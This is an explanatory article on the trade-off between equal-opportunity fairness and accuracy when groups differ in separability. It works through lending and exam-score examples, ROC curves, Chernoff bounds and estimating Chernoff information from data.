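# Why equal opportunity can cost accuracy when one group's positives and negatives are harder to tell apart

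## Equal opportunity, error rates and separable classes

Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are rules or computer programs that decide whom to accept and whom to reject. A classifier satisfies it when it wrongly rejects the same share of deserving people in every group, for instance among men and among women. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the criterion to machine learning in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

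Satisfying equal opportunity can reduce accuracy. One explanation is that the available information may distinguish deserving from undeserving people better in one group than in another. The most accurate rule for each group will then usually have a different rate of wrongful rejection, so making the rates equal means using a less accurate rule for at least one group. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gave this explanation a mathematical form. A bank that makes loans can illustrate the statistical ideas needed to follow it.

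### Labels, scores and errors

The bank receives applications from two groups, A and B, and must approve or refuse each one. It wants to know whether the applicant would repay, and this fact is the applicant's label. Applicants who would repay are positives, and those who would default are negatives. "Deserving" means only having a positive label.

The bank doesn't know the label when it decides. It combines features such as income, existing debts and payment history into a score that is higher for people who look more likely to repay. It approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off, which may be the same for both groups or set separately for each.

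Two kinds of mistake are possible. A false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid, and a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. (Analysts who predict default often call default the "positive" outcome, which swaps the two terms. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, names this as a frequent source of confusion.) Each mistake has a rate:

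- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of a group's positives whom the bank refuses.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of a group's negatives whom the bank approves.

The denominators matter. Suppose 1,000 people from group A apply, of whom 600 would repay. The bank refuses 90 of the 600, so the FNR is 15%. It approves 80 of the other 400, so the FPR is 20%. Neither rate depends on how many positives the group contains. That quantity is the base rate, here 60%, and it comes in only when the two rates combine into an overall error rate:

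error rate = base rate × FNR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Group A's error rate is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, so group A's accuracy is 83%.

A useless rule can still have high accuracy. If 950 of every 1,000 applicants would repay, a bank that approves everybody is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of positives approved and the share of negatives refused. The bank that approves everybody scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. In the earlier example, balanced accuracy is the average of 85% and 80%, or 82.5%. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to performance measures for image analysis, points out that accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when there are as many positives as negatives. Dutta and colleagues assume equal numbers of positives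 and negatives in each group for simplicity, so their results about accuracy also apply to balanced accuracy.

They also assume that the bank knows the population exactly, as if it had unlimited past data. This is unrealistic, but it rules out a shortage of data as the cause of the conflict between equal opportunity and accuracy. A bank with few records from group B might treat that group badly only because it had too little data to judge the applications well, and more records would fix that. The conflict can persist even after the bank has learned all it can from its features.

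### The most accurate rule for one group

If 70% of the group A applicants who share the same features would repay, approving them all is a mistake for 30% of them, and refusing them all is a mistake for 70%. The bank therefore makes the fewest errors by approving them all. The same reasoning holds for every other combination of features, so the most accurate rule for the group is to accept whenever a positive label is more likely than not. This rule is the group-optimal classifier, which statisticians call the Bayes classifier. It still errs on 30% of the applicants in this example, and no other rule using the same features would do better, because the features do not distinguish those who would default from those who would repay.

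There is a second way to write the rule, which separates the evidence about an applicant from the make-up of the group. Let f(x) be the frequency of the features x among the group's positives and g(x) their frequency among its negatives. The ratio f(x)/g(x) is the likelihood ratio. A value of 2 means that these features are twice as common among people who repay as among people who default. If π is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

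probability of repayment given x = π f(x) / [π f(x) + (1 − π) g(x)]

This exceeds one half exactly when

f(x)/g(x) > (1 − π)/π

The group-optimal classifier is a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, and the base rate determines where the cut-off lies. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe the ratio as the strength of the evidence and the cut-off as the strength required. At a base rate of 50%, the cut-off is 1. If 60% of a group would repay, the cut-off is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so an applicant with a ratio of 2 passes and has a 75% chance of repaying. If only 20% would repay, the cut-off is 4. An applicant with a ratio of 2 then has a 33% chance of repaying, and the bank should refuse.

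So far, the two mistakes have counted equally, as they do in accuracy. A real bank usually loses more on a default than it gains on a repaid loan, which raises the threshold for lending but leaves the reasoning the same. In the lending study by Hardt and colleagues, a bad loan costs 82/18 times as much as a missed good one, or about 4.6 times, so the most profitable rule is to lend only when the chance of repayment is above 82%.

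Because f, g and the base rate can all differ between groups, the group-optimal cut-off can differ too. A bank that applies a separate cut-off to each group uses group membership, which some people object to on principle. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule may amount to disparate treatment, the explicit use of a protected attribute such as race or sex. They allow it anyway because it gives the bank more room to reduce disparities in outcome, and because a rule that ignores membership is the special case in which both groups get the same score and cut-off.

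### The ROC curve

A bank that lowers its cut-off refuses fewer people who would repay and lends to more people who would default, so its FNR falls and its FPR rises. Plotting the error rates as the cut-off moves from the top of the scale to the bottom gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. By convention, the horizontal axis is the FPR and the vertical axis is the true-positive rate, which is 1 − FNR. The curve begins at the lower left, where the bank approves nobody, and ends at the upper right, where it approves everyone. A useless score gives a straight diagonal line, and better scores give curves that bow towards the upper-left corner, where both error rates are zero.

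The likelihood ratio has the highest ROC curve of any score based on the given features. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in the 1930s that, for any FPR the bank will tolerate, a cut-off on the likelihood ratio gives the lowest attainable FNR. The curve is therefore a frontier, and the bank cannot reach any point above it with these features.

The group-optimal classifier is the point on this frontier where applicants just below the cut-off are as likely to default as to repay. Moving the cut-off in either direction adds more errors of one kind than it removes of the other.

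### Equal opportunity and its rivals

A classifier satisfies equal opportunity when the FNR is the same in every group. Hardt and colleagues state this equivalently as equal true-positive rates. In lending, it means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. The criterion does not restrict approval rates for people who would default, so a bank may approve 10% of them in group A and 30% in group B.

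Equalised odds, the stricter criterion from the same paper, requires both equal FNRs and equal FPRs. A plot with one ROC curve for each group shows the difference. For equal opportunity, the bank needs a point on each curve at the same height, which it can always reach with one fixed cut-off per group if the curves are continuous. For equalised odds, both groups must be at the same point. Where the curves differ, that point cannot be above either of them, so the bank is limited by the lower curve. It may also have to approve some applicants in the middle of the scale by lottery.

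An older criterion, demographic parity, ignores labels and requires the bank to approve the same fraction of applicants from each group. Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to it, which they credit to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and co-authors. A bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully in group A and approving people at random in group B, as long as the fractions matched. It can also force a bank to make mistakes when it would otherwise make none.

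A bank with perfect foresight illustrates the second complaint. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. Without a fairness constraint, the bank approves exactly these people and makes no errors. Demographic parity forbids this because it requires equal approval rates. If the bank approves half of each group, it must reject 10 good applicants in every 100 from group A and lend to 10 bad ones in every 100 from group B, so its error rate is 10% in each group. No other shared approval rate can bring the sum of the two error rates below 20%. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under demographic parity this sum is at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

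Equal opportunity imposes no such penalty on the bank with perfect foresight. The bank refuses no good applicant in either group, so both FNRs are zero and therefore equal. It also satisfies equalised odds, since both FPRs are zero. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) write that one of the original motivations for equal opportunity was that the most accurate classifier satisfies it automatically whenever the features fully determine the label. Hardt and colleagues also argued that their criterion becomes easier to meet as predictions improve, so a bank would want better predictions whether it was pursuing accuracy or fairness.

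They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute, divided into four groups. For each rule, they calculated what share of the maximum possible profit a lender would keep at the cost ratio given above.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

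These figures measure profit rather than accuracy, and their exact values depend on the assumed costs. The ordering still fits the argument, since equal opportunity gives up less than a quarter as much profit as demographic parity. It does give up some profit, however. Credit scores are imperfect predictors, so the guarantee for perfect predictors does not apply to them.

### Overlap

A score predicts less accurately the more its distribution among positives overlaps with its distribution among negatives. In group A, the positives are people who would repay and the negatives are people who would default. If the two distributions do not overlap, a cut-off placed between them makes no mistakes. If they are identical, the score carries no information about who would repay. In most real cases they overlap partly, so any cut-off misclassifies some of the applicants in the shared region.

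When positives and negatives are equally numerous and each hump is scaled to have an area of 1, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is half the area that the two humps share, provided that the score preserves all the relevant information in the features. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as 0.5 × (1 − total variation distance), where the total variation distance is 1 minus the shared area. If the shared area is 0.4, the bank will be wrong about at least 20% of applicants, and if it is 0.6, at least 30%.

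Separability is how well the features distinguish a group's positives from its negatives. It is distinct from the base rate. Two groups can contain the same proportion of people who would repay, but the bank may find those people much harder to identify in one group than in the other. One measure of separability is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. It ranges from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Dutta and colleagues use another measure, Chernoff information, which approximates how small the group-optimal classifier's error can be.

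Separability differs between groups in practice. *Classification* reports that in the 2003 credit data, the ROC curve for white borrowers encloses a noticeably larger area than the curve for Black borrowers. A lower curve means the score is less predictive for that group, and Hardt and colleagues warn against reading such a gap as a difference in how often people default.

Dutta and colleagues focus on this kind of gap. They call the less separable group unprivileged and the more separable group privileged, and attribute the difference to features that are noisier records of the unprivileged group's true ability. Whatever the cause, the bank has two groups with different overlap and no perfect predictor for either. Each group has its own most accurate cut-off, with its own FNR. Equal opportunity requires the bank to make those two rates equal, which can reduce accuracy.

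## A worked example with exam scores

Dutta and colleagues illustrate their account with a small example about exam scores. They use error exponents, a logarithmic measure of how rare errors are, and give no ordinary error rates. The ordinary rates are easy to calculate, and they show how many people each way of satisfying equal opportunity would affect.

Suppose a college admits applicants on the result of one exam. Positives are applicants who would pass the course, and negatives are applicants who would fail it. The two groups of applicants are the same size, and half of each group are positives. The scores of a group's positives follow a normal curve, the familiar symmetrical bell shape, and so do the scores of its negatives. Every curve has a standard deviation of 1 point, which means that about two-thirds of the scores lie within 1 point of the average. The averages are as follows:

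| | Negatives | Positives |
|---|---|---|
| More separable group | 0 | 4 |
| Less separable group | 1 | 4 |

The groups differ only in their negatives, who score 1 point higher on average in the less separable group and so look more like positives. Both groups have the same base rate, so a difference in base rates cannot explain any of the results that follow.

### The best cut-off for each group

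With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the group-optimal classifier accepts every score that is more common among positives than negatives. Two bell curves of the same size cross halfway between their averages, so the best cut-off is 2 in the more separable group and 2.5 in the less separable group.

(The paper prints the less separable group's cut-off as 1.5. This must be a slip, because the logarithm of that group's likelihood ratio at score x is 3x − 7.5, which is zero at 2.5. The slip matters to anyone checking the example. A cut-off of 1.5 would give the less separable group an FNR of only 0.6%, lower than the other group's, and would admit 31% of its negatives.)

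In the more separable group, the cut-off is 2 standard deviations below the positives' average and 2 above the negatives' average. According to *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, a table from the US standards agency NIST, 47.725% of the area under a normal curve lies between the average and a point 2 standard deviations away. Half the area lies on each side of the average, so 2.275% lies beyond that point. The FNR and the FPR are therefore both about 2.3%, and accuracy is about 97.7%. In the less separable group, the cut-off is only 1.5 standard deviations from each average, so both error rates are about 6.7% and accuracy is about 93.3%.

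If each group has 10,000 applicants, the college wrongly rejects about 114 of the 5,000 positives in the more separable group and 334 of the 5,000 in the less separable group. A deserving applicant is almost three times as likely to be wrongly rejected in the less separable group, so the most accurate pair of classifiers violates equal opportunity.

The less separable group has a higher cut-off, but both groups face the same standard of risk, because an applicant exactly at their group's cut-off has a 50% chance of being a positive. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves a more general result. If each person's score equals the actual chance that someone in their group with that score is a positive, the most accurate cut-off is the same in every group and depends only on the relative weight given to the two kinds of error. Exam scores don't meet this condition, since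 a score of 2.5 means a 50% chance of being a positive in the less separable group and an 88% chance in the more separable group. The college therefore needs a different exam cut-off for each group to apply the same standard of risk.

### Three ways to equalise

The college can satisfy equal opportunity in this example by using any single cut-off for everyone. Positives have the same distribution of scores in both groups, so the cut-off rejects the same share of positives in each group.

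| Cut-off | FNR | FPR, more separable group | FPR, less separable group | Accuracy, more separable group | Accuracy, less separable group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-optimal: 2 and 2.5 | 2.3% and 6.7% | 2.3% | 6.7% | 97.7% | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| 2 for both | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 97.7% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| 2.32 for both | 4.6% | 1.0% | 9.3% | 97.2% | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| 2.5 for both | 6.7% | 0.6% | 6.7% | 96.3% | 93.3% | 94.8% |

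A cut-off of 2 changes nothing for the more separable group. In the less separable group, the college now wrongly rejects 114 positives instead of 334, but it admits 793 negatives instead of 334. It corrects 220 mistakes but makes 459 new ones, so accuracy in this group falls to 90.9%. Dutta and colleagues work through this remedy in their example and propose it as a way to avoid lowering the more separable group's accuracy, which people often regard as actively harming that group.

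It is debatable whether the less separable group loses here. More of its deserving applicants are admitted than before, and the whole fall in accuracy comes from admitting more people who will fail. Those failures harm the college and may also harm the students themselves. Hardt and colleagues see it as an advantage of equal opportunity that the organisation using the classifier bears the burden of poor prediction. They argue that a lender or a college can pay for better prediction, while the people whose outcomes it predicts badly cannot.

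**A cut-off of 2.5** changes no decisions in the less separable group. In the more separable group, the college rejects 220 more positives and admits 83 fewer negatives, so accuracy falls to 96.3%. The FNRs become equal only because deserving applicants in the more separable group do worse, which philosophers call levelling down. Average accuracy is still half a point higher than with a cut-off of 2.

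A common cut-off of about 2.32 gives the fewest errors, about 983 among the 20,000 applicants, compared with 1,033 at 2.5 and 1,135 at 2. Without the equal opportunity requirement, the college would make 896 errors. The requirement lowers accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points in the more separable group and 0.3 in the less separable group.

Sharing the loss leads to fewer errors because small departures from a group's best cut-off add very few. Applicants just above or below it are almost as likely to be negatives as positives, so reversing the decisions about them corrects almost as many errors as it adds. Further away, each reversal adds more errors on average. The compromise is closer to 2.5 than to 2 because the less separable group has many more negatives in that range, 459 compared with 83, and lowering its cut-off lets them in.

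Under the compromise, the college no longer applies a single standard of risk to both groups. At a score of 2.32, an applicant from the more separable group has a 78% chance of being a positive, while one from the less separable group has a 37% chance. The college therefore rejects some applicants from one group who are much more likely to pass than some it admits from the other.

The best fair cut-off also depends on the measure of accuracy. Dutta and colleagues maximise the smallest of the groups' error exponents. By that measure, the best fair cut-off is 2.5, and only the more separable group loses accuracy.

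The relative size of the groups matters too. If only one applicant in ten belonged to the less separable group, the common cut-off with the fewest errors would be about 2.08. Accuracy would stay at 97.7% in the large group but fall from 93.3% to 91.6% in the small one. A college minimizing its total errors would therefore put nearly all of the loss of accuracy on the minority, although it would also reject fewer of the minority's deserving applicants, whose FNR would fall from 6.7% to 2.7%.

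No shared FNR gives both groups their best accuracy. Each group has only one most accurate cut-off, and these cut-offs produce FNRs of 2.3% and 6.7%, so requiring equal FNRs makes the rule less accurate for at least one group. A more elaborate rule would not help. The likelihood ratio rises with the exam score in both groups, so by the Neyman-Pearson lemma a simple cut-off already gives the lowest possible FPR for any chosen FNR.

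The college can still choose which group loses accuracy. Moving the common cut-off from 2 to 2.5 shifts the loss from the less separable group to the more separable one. Outside that range, both groups lose accuracy. A common cut-off of 3 satisfies equal opportunity, but it rejects 15.9% of the positives in each group and reduces accuracy to 92.0% in the more separable group and 90.9% in the other.

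### The same choices on two ROC curves

On a plot of the two ROC curves, the more separable group's curve lies above the other everywhere except at the ends. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett find the best point on such a curve by drawing straight lines, each joining all the points with the same expected cost. When positives and negatives are equally numerous and both errors cost the same, these lines have a slope of 1, and lines closer to the upper-left corner represent fewer errors. The group-optimal classifier is at the point where the group's curve touches the line closest to that corner that still reaches it.

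For the more separable group, the line touches at a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a true-positive rate of 97.7%. For the less separable group, it touches at 6.7% and 93.3%. The true-positive rates differ, so the two points violate equal opportunity.

To satisfy equal opportunity, the college can pick any horizontal line and use the points where it crosses the two curves. A line at a TPR of 97.7% passes through the more separable group's best point but meets the lower curve at an FPR of 15.9%. A line at 93.3% passes through the less separable group's best point but meets the upper curve at an FPR of 0.6%, well to the left of the more separable group's best point. The compromise is a line at about 95.4%, which passes through neither group's best point.

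The plot shows the loss of accuracy as a horizontal gap between a group's curve and the sloping line that touches it. At a height of 97.7%, the less separable group's sloping line is at an FPR of 11.1% and its curve is at 15.9%, a gap of 4.8 percentage points. Negatives are half of the group, so the loss of accuracy is half the gap, or 2.4 points. Hardt and colleagues use the same gap to search for the height that satisfies equal opportunity with the smallest loss of accuracy.

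Equalised odds would reduce average accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the most accurate form of equal opportunity, because the lower curve would limit both groups. The most accurate option would be to use the less separable group's best point for both, which gives each group an accuracy of 93.3%. The college would have to make worse decisions about the more separable group than the exam allows, and decisions about the other group would not improve.

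### Why a common cut-off is usually not enough

Hardt and colleagues point out that if people with the same label have the same score distribution in every group, any common cut-off satisfies equalised odds. For equal opportunity, the distributions need to match only among positives. The exam example meets this weaker condition by design, since the positives in both groups average 4 with the same spread.

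A common cut-off no longer gives equal opportunity if the exam marks everyone in the less separable group 1 point lower, so that its negatives average 0 and its positives average 3. The exam still distinguishes that group's positives from its negatives as well as before, and the ROC curve is the same. But a common cut-off of 2 now rejects 15.9% of the positives in the less separable group and 2.3% in the other. To reproduce the results in the table, the college must set the less separable group's cut-off 1 point lower each time, for example at 1 when the other group's is 2. The accuracies and the choice of who loses are then unchanged.

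A single cut-off for all groups also violated equal opportunity in credit scoring. American lenders commonly require a score of 620 for their best interest rates. In the 2003 data, Hardt and colleagues found that among borrowers who would not default, Black borrowers were much less likely to reach 620 than white or Asian borrowers.

The group with the lower ROC curve can need the higher cut-off. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) illustrates this with two ROC curves that never cross. A cut-off of 60% for the advantaged group accepts about 63% of its positives. Accepting the same share of the disadvantaged group's positives requires a cut-off of about 70%.

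## Chernoff information as a measure of separability

In the exam example, a table of the normal curve was enough to find every error rate. Exact rates are often harder to calculate with many features or less convenient distributions, so Dutta and colleagues use upper bounds on the error rates and derive their measure of separability from those bounds.

In this section, P1(x) and P0(x) replace the earlier f(x) and g(x) as the frequencies of the features x among a group's positives and negatives. The classifier calculates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, T(x) = log[P1(x)/P0(x)], and accepts anyone for whom T(x) is at least τ. All logarithms are natural. When the group has equal numbers of positives and negatives, the group-optimal cut-off is a likelihood ratio of 1, which corresponds to τ = 0.

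### A bound on each error rate

Markov's inequality limits the share of a population that can have a large value of something that is never negative. If people's average savings are $10,000, at most a tenth of them can have $100,000 or more, since a larger share would push the average above $10,000 even if everyone else had nothing. In general, the share of people with a value of at least *a* is no more than the average divided by *a*.

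T can be negative, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. It does apply to e^(uT), where u is any positive number. This quantity is always positive and rises with T, so T reaches τ exactly when e^(uT) reaches e^(uτ). The false-positive rate is the share of negatives for whom this happens, which gives

FPR ≤ (average of e^(uT) among negatives) / e^(uτ)

This is the Chernoff bound, which holds for every positive u but is much tighter for some values than for others. In the less separable group of the exam example, T = 3x − 7.5 at exam score x. For the group-optimal classifier, u = 0.2 gives an upper bound of 49% on the FPR and u = 0.9 gives 67%. The best choice, u = 0.5, gives 32.5%, while the actual FPR is 6.7%.

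The bound on the false-negative rate works the same way with a negative u, which makes e^(uT) large when T is low:

FNR ≤ (average of e^(uT) among positives) / e^(uτ)

### Reading the exponents from tangents

The logarithms of the two averages are the log-generating functions:

Λ0(u) = log(average of e^(uT) among negatives)

Λ1(u) = log(average of e^(uT) among positives)

The bound on the FPR is then e raised to the power −[uτ − Λ0(u)], and the best u is the one that makes the bracket as large as possible. This largest value is the error exponent for false positives, and the one for false negatives has the same form:

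E_FP(τ) = maximum over u > 0 of [uτ − Λ0(u)]

E_FN(τ) = maximum over u < 0 of [uτ − Λ1(u)]

Each error rate is at most e^(−E). Adding 1 to an exponent divides the bound by about 2.7.

Both exponents can be read off a graph as long as τ lies between the average T of the negatives and the average T of the positives. Λ0 is a bowl-shaped curve through the origin, and the bracket uτ − Λ0(u) is the vertical gap between that curve and the line of slope τ through the origin. The gap is widest where the curve has slope τ, and its size there is E_FP. The tangent at that point is parallel to the line and lies E_FP below it, so it crosses the vertical axis at −E_FP. The tangent of slope τ to Λ1 crosses the axis at −E_FN.

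For a likelihood ratio, one curve is enough. Since e^(uT) equals (P1/P0)^u, averaging it over the negatives gives

Λ0(u) = log Σ P0(x)^(1−u) P1(x)^u

where the sum runs over all feature values and becomes an integral for continuous ones. Averaging over the positives adds 1 to the power of P1 and takes 1 from the power of P0, so Λ1(u) = Λ0(u + 1). In other words, Λ1 is the same curve moved one unit to the left. A single tangent to Λ0 therefore gives both exponents: its height is −E_FP at u = 0 and −E_FN at u = 1. A line of slope τ rises by τ between those two points, so

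E_FP − E_FN = τ

The exponents are equal when the cut-off is zero and at no other cut-off. The less separable exam group shows how they move:

| Exam cut-off | τ | E_FP | Bound on FPR | Actual FPR | E_FN | Bound on FNR | Actual FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 15.9% | 2 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.125 | 32.5% | 6.7% | 1.125 | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.5 | 60.7% | 15.9% |

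In this example, the actual error rates are also equal at τ = 0 because the two bell curves have the same shape. In general, equal exponents mean only that the two error rates have the same upper bound.

### The definition and the normal case

Dutta and colleagues define the exponent of a group's overall error as the smaller of its two exponents, since the larger error rate dominates the average. Moving the cut-off away from zero raises one exponent and lowers the other, so the smaller one is greatest at zero. The tangent is then flat and touches the curve at its lowest point. The depth of that point is the Chernoff information:

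C(P0, P1) = −min over u in (0,1) of log Σ P0(x)^(1−u) P1(x)^u

The curve is zero at u = 0 and u = 1, where the sum is the total probability of one class, so its minimum lies between them. Nielsen (2022) proves in *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* that only one value of u attains the minimum unless the two distributions are identical, in which case the curve is flat and C is 0. Swapping positives and negatives doesn't change C, and neither does changing the base rate, which isn't in the formula.

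For normal scores with equal spread, the calculation takes two lines. If the averages are d standard deviations apart, then

Λ0(u) = (d²/2) × u(u − 1)

This is lowest at u = 1/2, which gives C = d²/8. In the exam example, the averages are 4 standard deviations apart in the more separable group, so C = 16/8 = 2, and 3 standard deviations apart in the less separable group, so C = 9/8 = 1.125. The formula also applies to several independent features with the same spread, if d is the straight-line distance between the two average points.

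### Total variation, Bhattacharyya and KL

Several other measures describe how far apart two distributions are. The total variation distance, or 1 minus the shared area, gives the accuracy itself. The earlier formula for the lowest error rate is equivalent to

highest balanced accuracy = (1 + total variation distance) / 2

Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, proves the error-rate version. At each feature value, the best classifier misclassifies the less likely class, so with equal base rates its error is half the sum, over all feature values, of the smaller of P0 and P1. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference, and substituting this into the error gives the formula exactly.

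The Chernoff bound replaces that minimum with a smoother upper bound. The smaller of two positive numbers a and b is never more than a^(1−u) b^u, and the sum of these products is often easy to calculate when the sum of minimums is not. It has a simple formula for normal, Poisson and gamma distributions, for example. This is the main reason to prefer C to total variation, although C determines only a bound on the error.

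The Bhattacharyya distance is the same expression with u fixed at 1/2. It can't exceed C, and it equals C for two normal curves of the same width. When the widths differ, the best u moves away from 1/2. Nielsen's 2022 paper gives an example in which one normal curve has twice the variance of the other, and the best weight on the narrower curve is about 0.42.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the log-likelihood ratio T over the positives, or of −T over the negatives, and the two averages generally differ. On the graph of Λ0, the KL divergences are the steepness of the curve at its two ends, whereas C is its depth at the lowest point between them. KL divergence therefore describes how strong the evidence is about a typical applicant, while errors come from atypical ones. If some feature value occurs only among positives, the KL divergence from the positives' distribution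 to the negatives' is infinite, even if the value is so rare that it hardly affects accuracy.

C can be written as a KL divergence. Multiplying P0^(1−u) by P1^u and rescaling gives a distribution that lies between the two classes. At the best u, this distribution has the same KL divergence to both classes, and that shared value is C. In the less separable exam group, the distribution at the best u is a normal curve centred on 2.5, halfway between the averages of 1 and 4.

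| | More separable group | Less separable group |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Chernoff information | 2 | 1.125 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 2 | 1.125 |
| KL divergence, either direction | 8 | 4.5 |

The groups rank in the same order in all five rows. This would be true of any two groups with equal-width normal scores, because every measure then depends only on d.

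### How closely it tracks accuracy

The bound is loose for a single decision. In the more separable group, e^(−2) is 0.135, while the actual FNR and FPR are both 0.023, about a sixth of that. For equal base rates, Nielsen's 2014 paper gives a tighter bound on the average error, half of e^(−C). This lowers the limit to 0.068, which is still about three times the actual error.

Dutta and colleagues describe the Chernoff bound as "pretty tight", arguing that for normal distributions the true error differs from the bound by a factor that has little effect on the exponent. In their own example, though, the effect is large, since the negative logarithm of the true error, 0.023, is 3.8, almost twice the Chernoff exponent of 2.

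They also point out that the Bhattacharyya distance limits the error from below as well as from above. Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, state both limits. With equal base rates, and with B for the sum of √(P0 P1) over all feature values, they are

½ − ½√(1 − B²) ≤ error ≤ ½B

The limits are 0.5% and 6.8% for the more separable exam group, and 2.7% and 16.2% for the less separable group. Because these ranges overlap, the limits alone can't establish which group has the more accurate classifier, even though the first group's Chernoff information is nearly double the second's.

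The exponent becomes exact as a rate over many independent observations. Suppose each applicant sat n independent exams, all with the same pair of distributions. The values of T would add up, the curve Λ0 would be n times as deep, and the exponent would be nC. As n grows, the negative logarithm of the true error, divided by n, approaches C. In the more separable group, this rate is 3.78 for one exam, 2.59 for four, 2.13 for 25 and 2.04 for 100. Even with 100 exams, the true error is about 50 times smaller than e^(−200), but the effect of that factor on the rate vanishes as n grows because its logarithm is divided by n.

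Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* that Chernoff information tightly characterises the best possible classifier "given sufficiently large data". This phrase is easy to misread because n in the theorem counts independent observations of the same applicant, not past applicants. A college with one exam score per applicant has n = 1, however many records it keeps.

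The bound is loose, and it doesn't always rank groups correctly by separability. Suppose the bank has only one yes-or-no signal about each applicant in group A, and the signal is right 90% of the time for both positives and negatives. The best accuracy is 90%. At u = 1/2 the sum is 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, so C = −log 0.6, or about 0.51.

In group B, the signal is missing for half of the applicants, regardless of whether they would repay, and is right 99.9% of the time for the rest. The bank can only guess about applicants with no signal, so its best accuracy is about 75%. These applicants contribute 0.5 to the sum and the rest contribute √(0.999 × 0.001), or about 0.03. The total is 0.53, so C is about 0.63. Group B is therefore the more separable group by Chernoff information, even though the bank makes two and a half times as many errors there.

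The two signals' error rates lie near opposite ends of the range that the Bhattacharyya limits allow. Group A's error of 10% is exactly the lower limit for B = 0.6, and group B's error of 25% is close to its upper limit of 27%. Chernoff information gives heavy weight to near-certain evidence about some applicants, because over repeated observations that evidence would eventually turn up for everyone. With ten or more independent readings of each applicant, group B's signal would produce fewer errors than group A's, but a single reading provides no evidence about half of group B's applicants.

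This kind of reversal can happen only when the groups' distributions differ in shape. Missing records could cause such a difference, for instance if many people in one group have no credit history. Total variation ranks the two groups correctly, at 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, as it must when it determines accuracy exactly.

Differences in C are also hard to interpret. Nichani and colleagues call the absolute difference between two groups' values the Chernoff difference, and in the exam example it is 0.875. There it corresponds to an accuracy gap of 4.4 percentage points. For other pairs of equal-width normal groups, the same difference can mean almost anything:

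| Chernoff information of the two groups | Accuracy of the two groups | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.875 | 50% and 90.7% | 41 points |
| 1.125 and 2 | 93.3% and 97.7% | 4.4 points |
| 4 and 4.875 | 99.77% and 99.91% | 0.14 points |

Exponents are logarithms, so subtracting them compares error rates by their ratio. Nichani and colleagues acknowledge this and note that equal opportunity is usually measured by subtracting the rates themselves. They prove that the difference between the rates lies between two multiples of the difference between their logarithms. These multiples depend on how large the error rates are, so we can't convert the Chernoff difference into a number of applicants unless we already know those rates.

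### Estimating it from data

A real lender has records of past applicants and does not know P0 or P1. Dutta and colleagues left the estimation of Chernoff information from data to future work. Nichani and colleagues have since built an estimator that uses a neural network, which they call Chernoff Information Neural Estimation (CINE). It relies on the fact that the sum in the definition is an average over negatives:

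Σ P0(x)^(1−u) P1(x)^u = average among negatives of [P1(x)/P0(x)]^u

The estimator therefore needs only the ratio of the two densities, which is easier to learn than each density separately. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network estimates the density ratio. If positives and negatives hardly overlap, learning the ratio in one go is difficult, so the method imagines a continuous path of distributions leading from one class to the other. The network learns how quickly the logarithm of the density changes along the path, and adding up those changes gives the logarithm of the full ratio.
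2. For a given u, the program raises the estimated ratio to the power u for each negative in the sample and takes the average. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that a random sample stands in for the whole population.
3. The program searches for the u between 0 and 1 that makes the logarithm of this average smallest. The search is easy because the curve is convex, so it has no false minimum in which to get stuck.

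Training the network took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and accounted for nearly all the computing time.

Nichani and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial normal data, for which they could compute the correct value by other means. They used 10,000 samples per class and repeated each estimate five times. In two dimensions, with equal spread in both classes, the estimates closely matched the exact formula over a wide range of spreads. In five dimensions, with one class twice as variable as the other, they compared the estimates with results from a search algorithm in Nielsen's 2022 paper. That algorithm repeatedly halves the range of possible u, but it works only for normal data with known parameters. The neural estimates were close to its results without using this information, including when the researchers added noise to the data.

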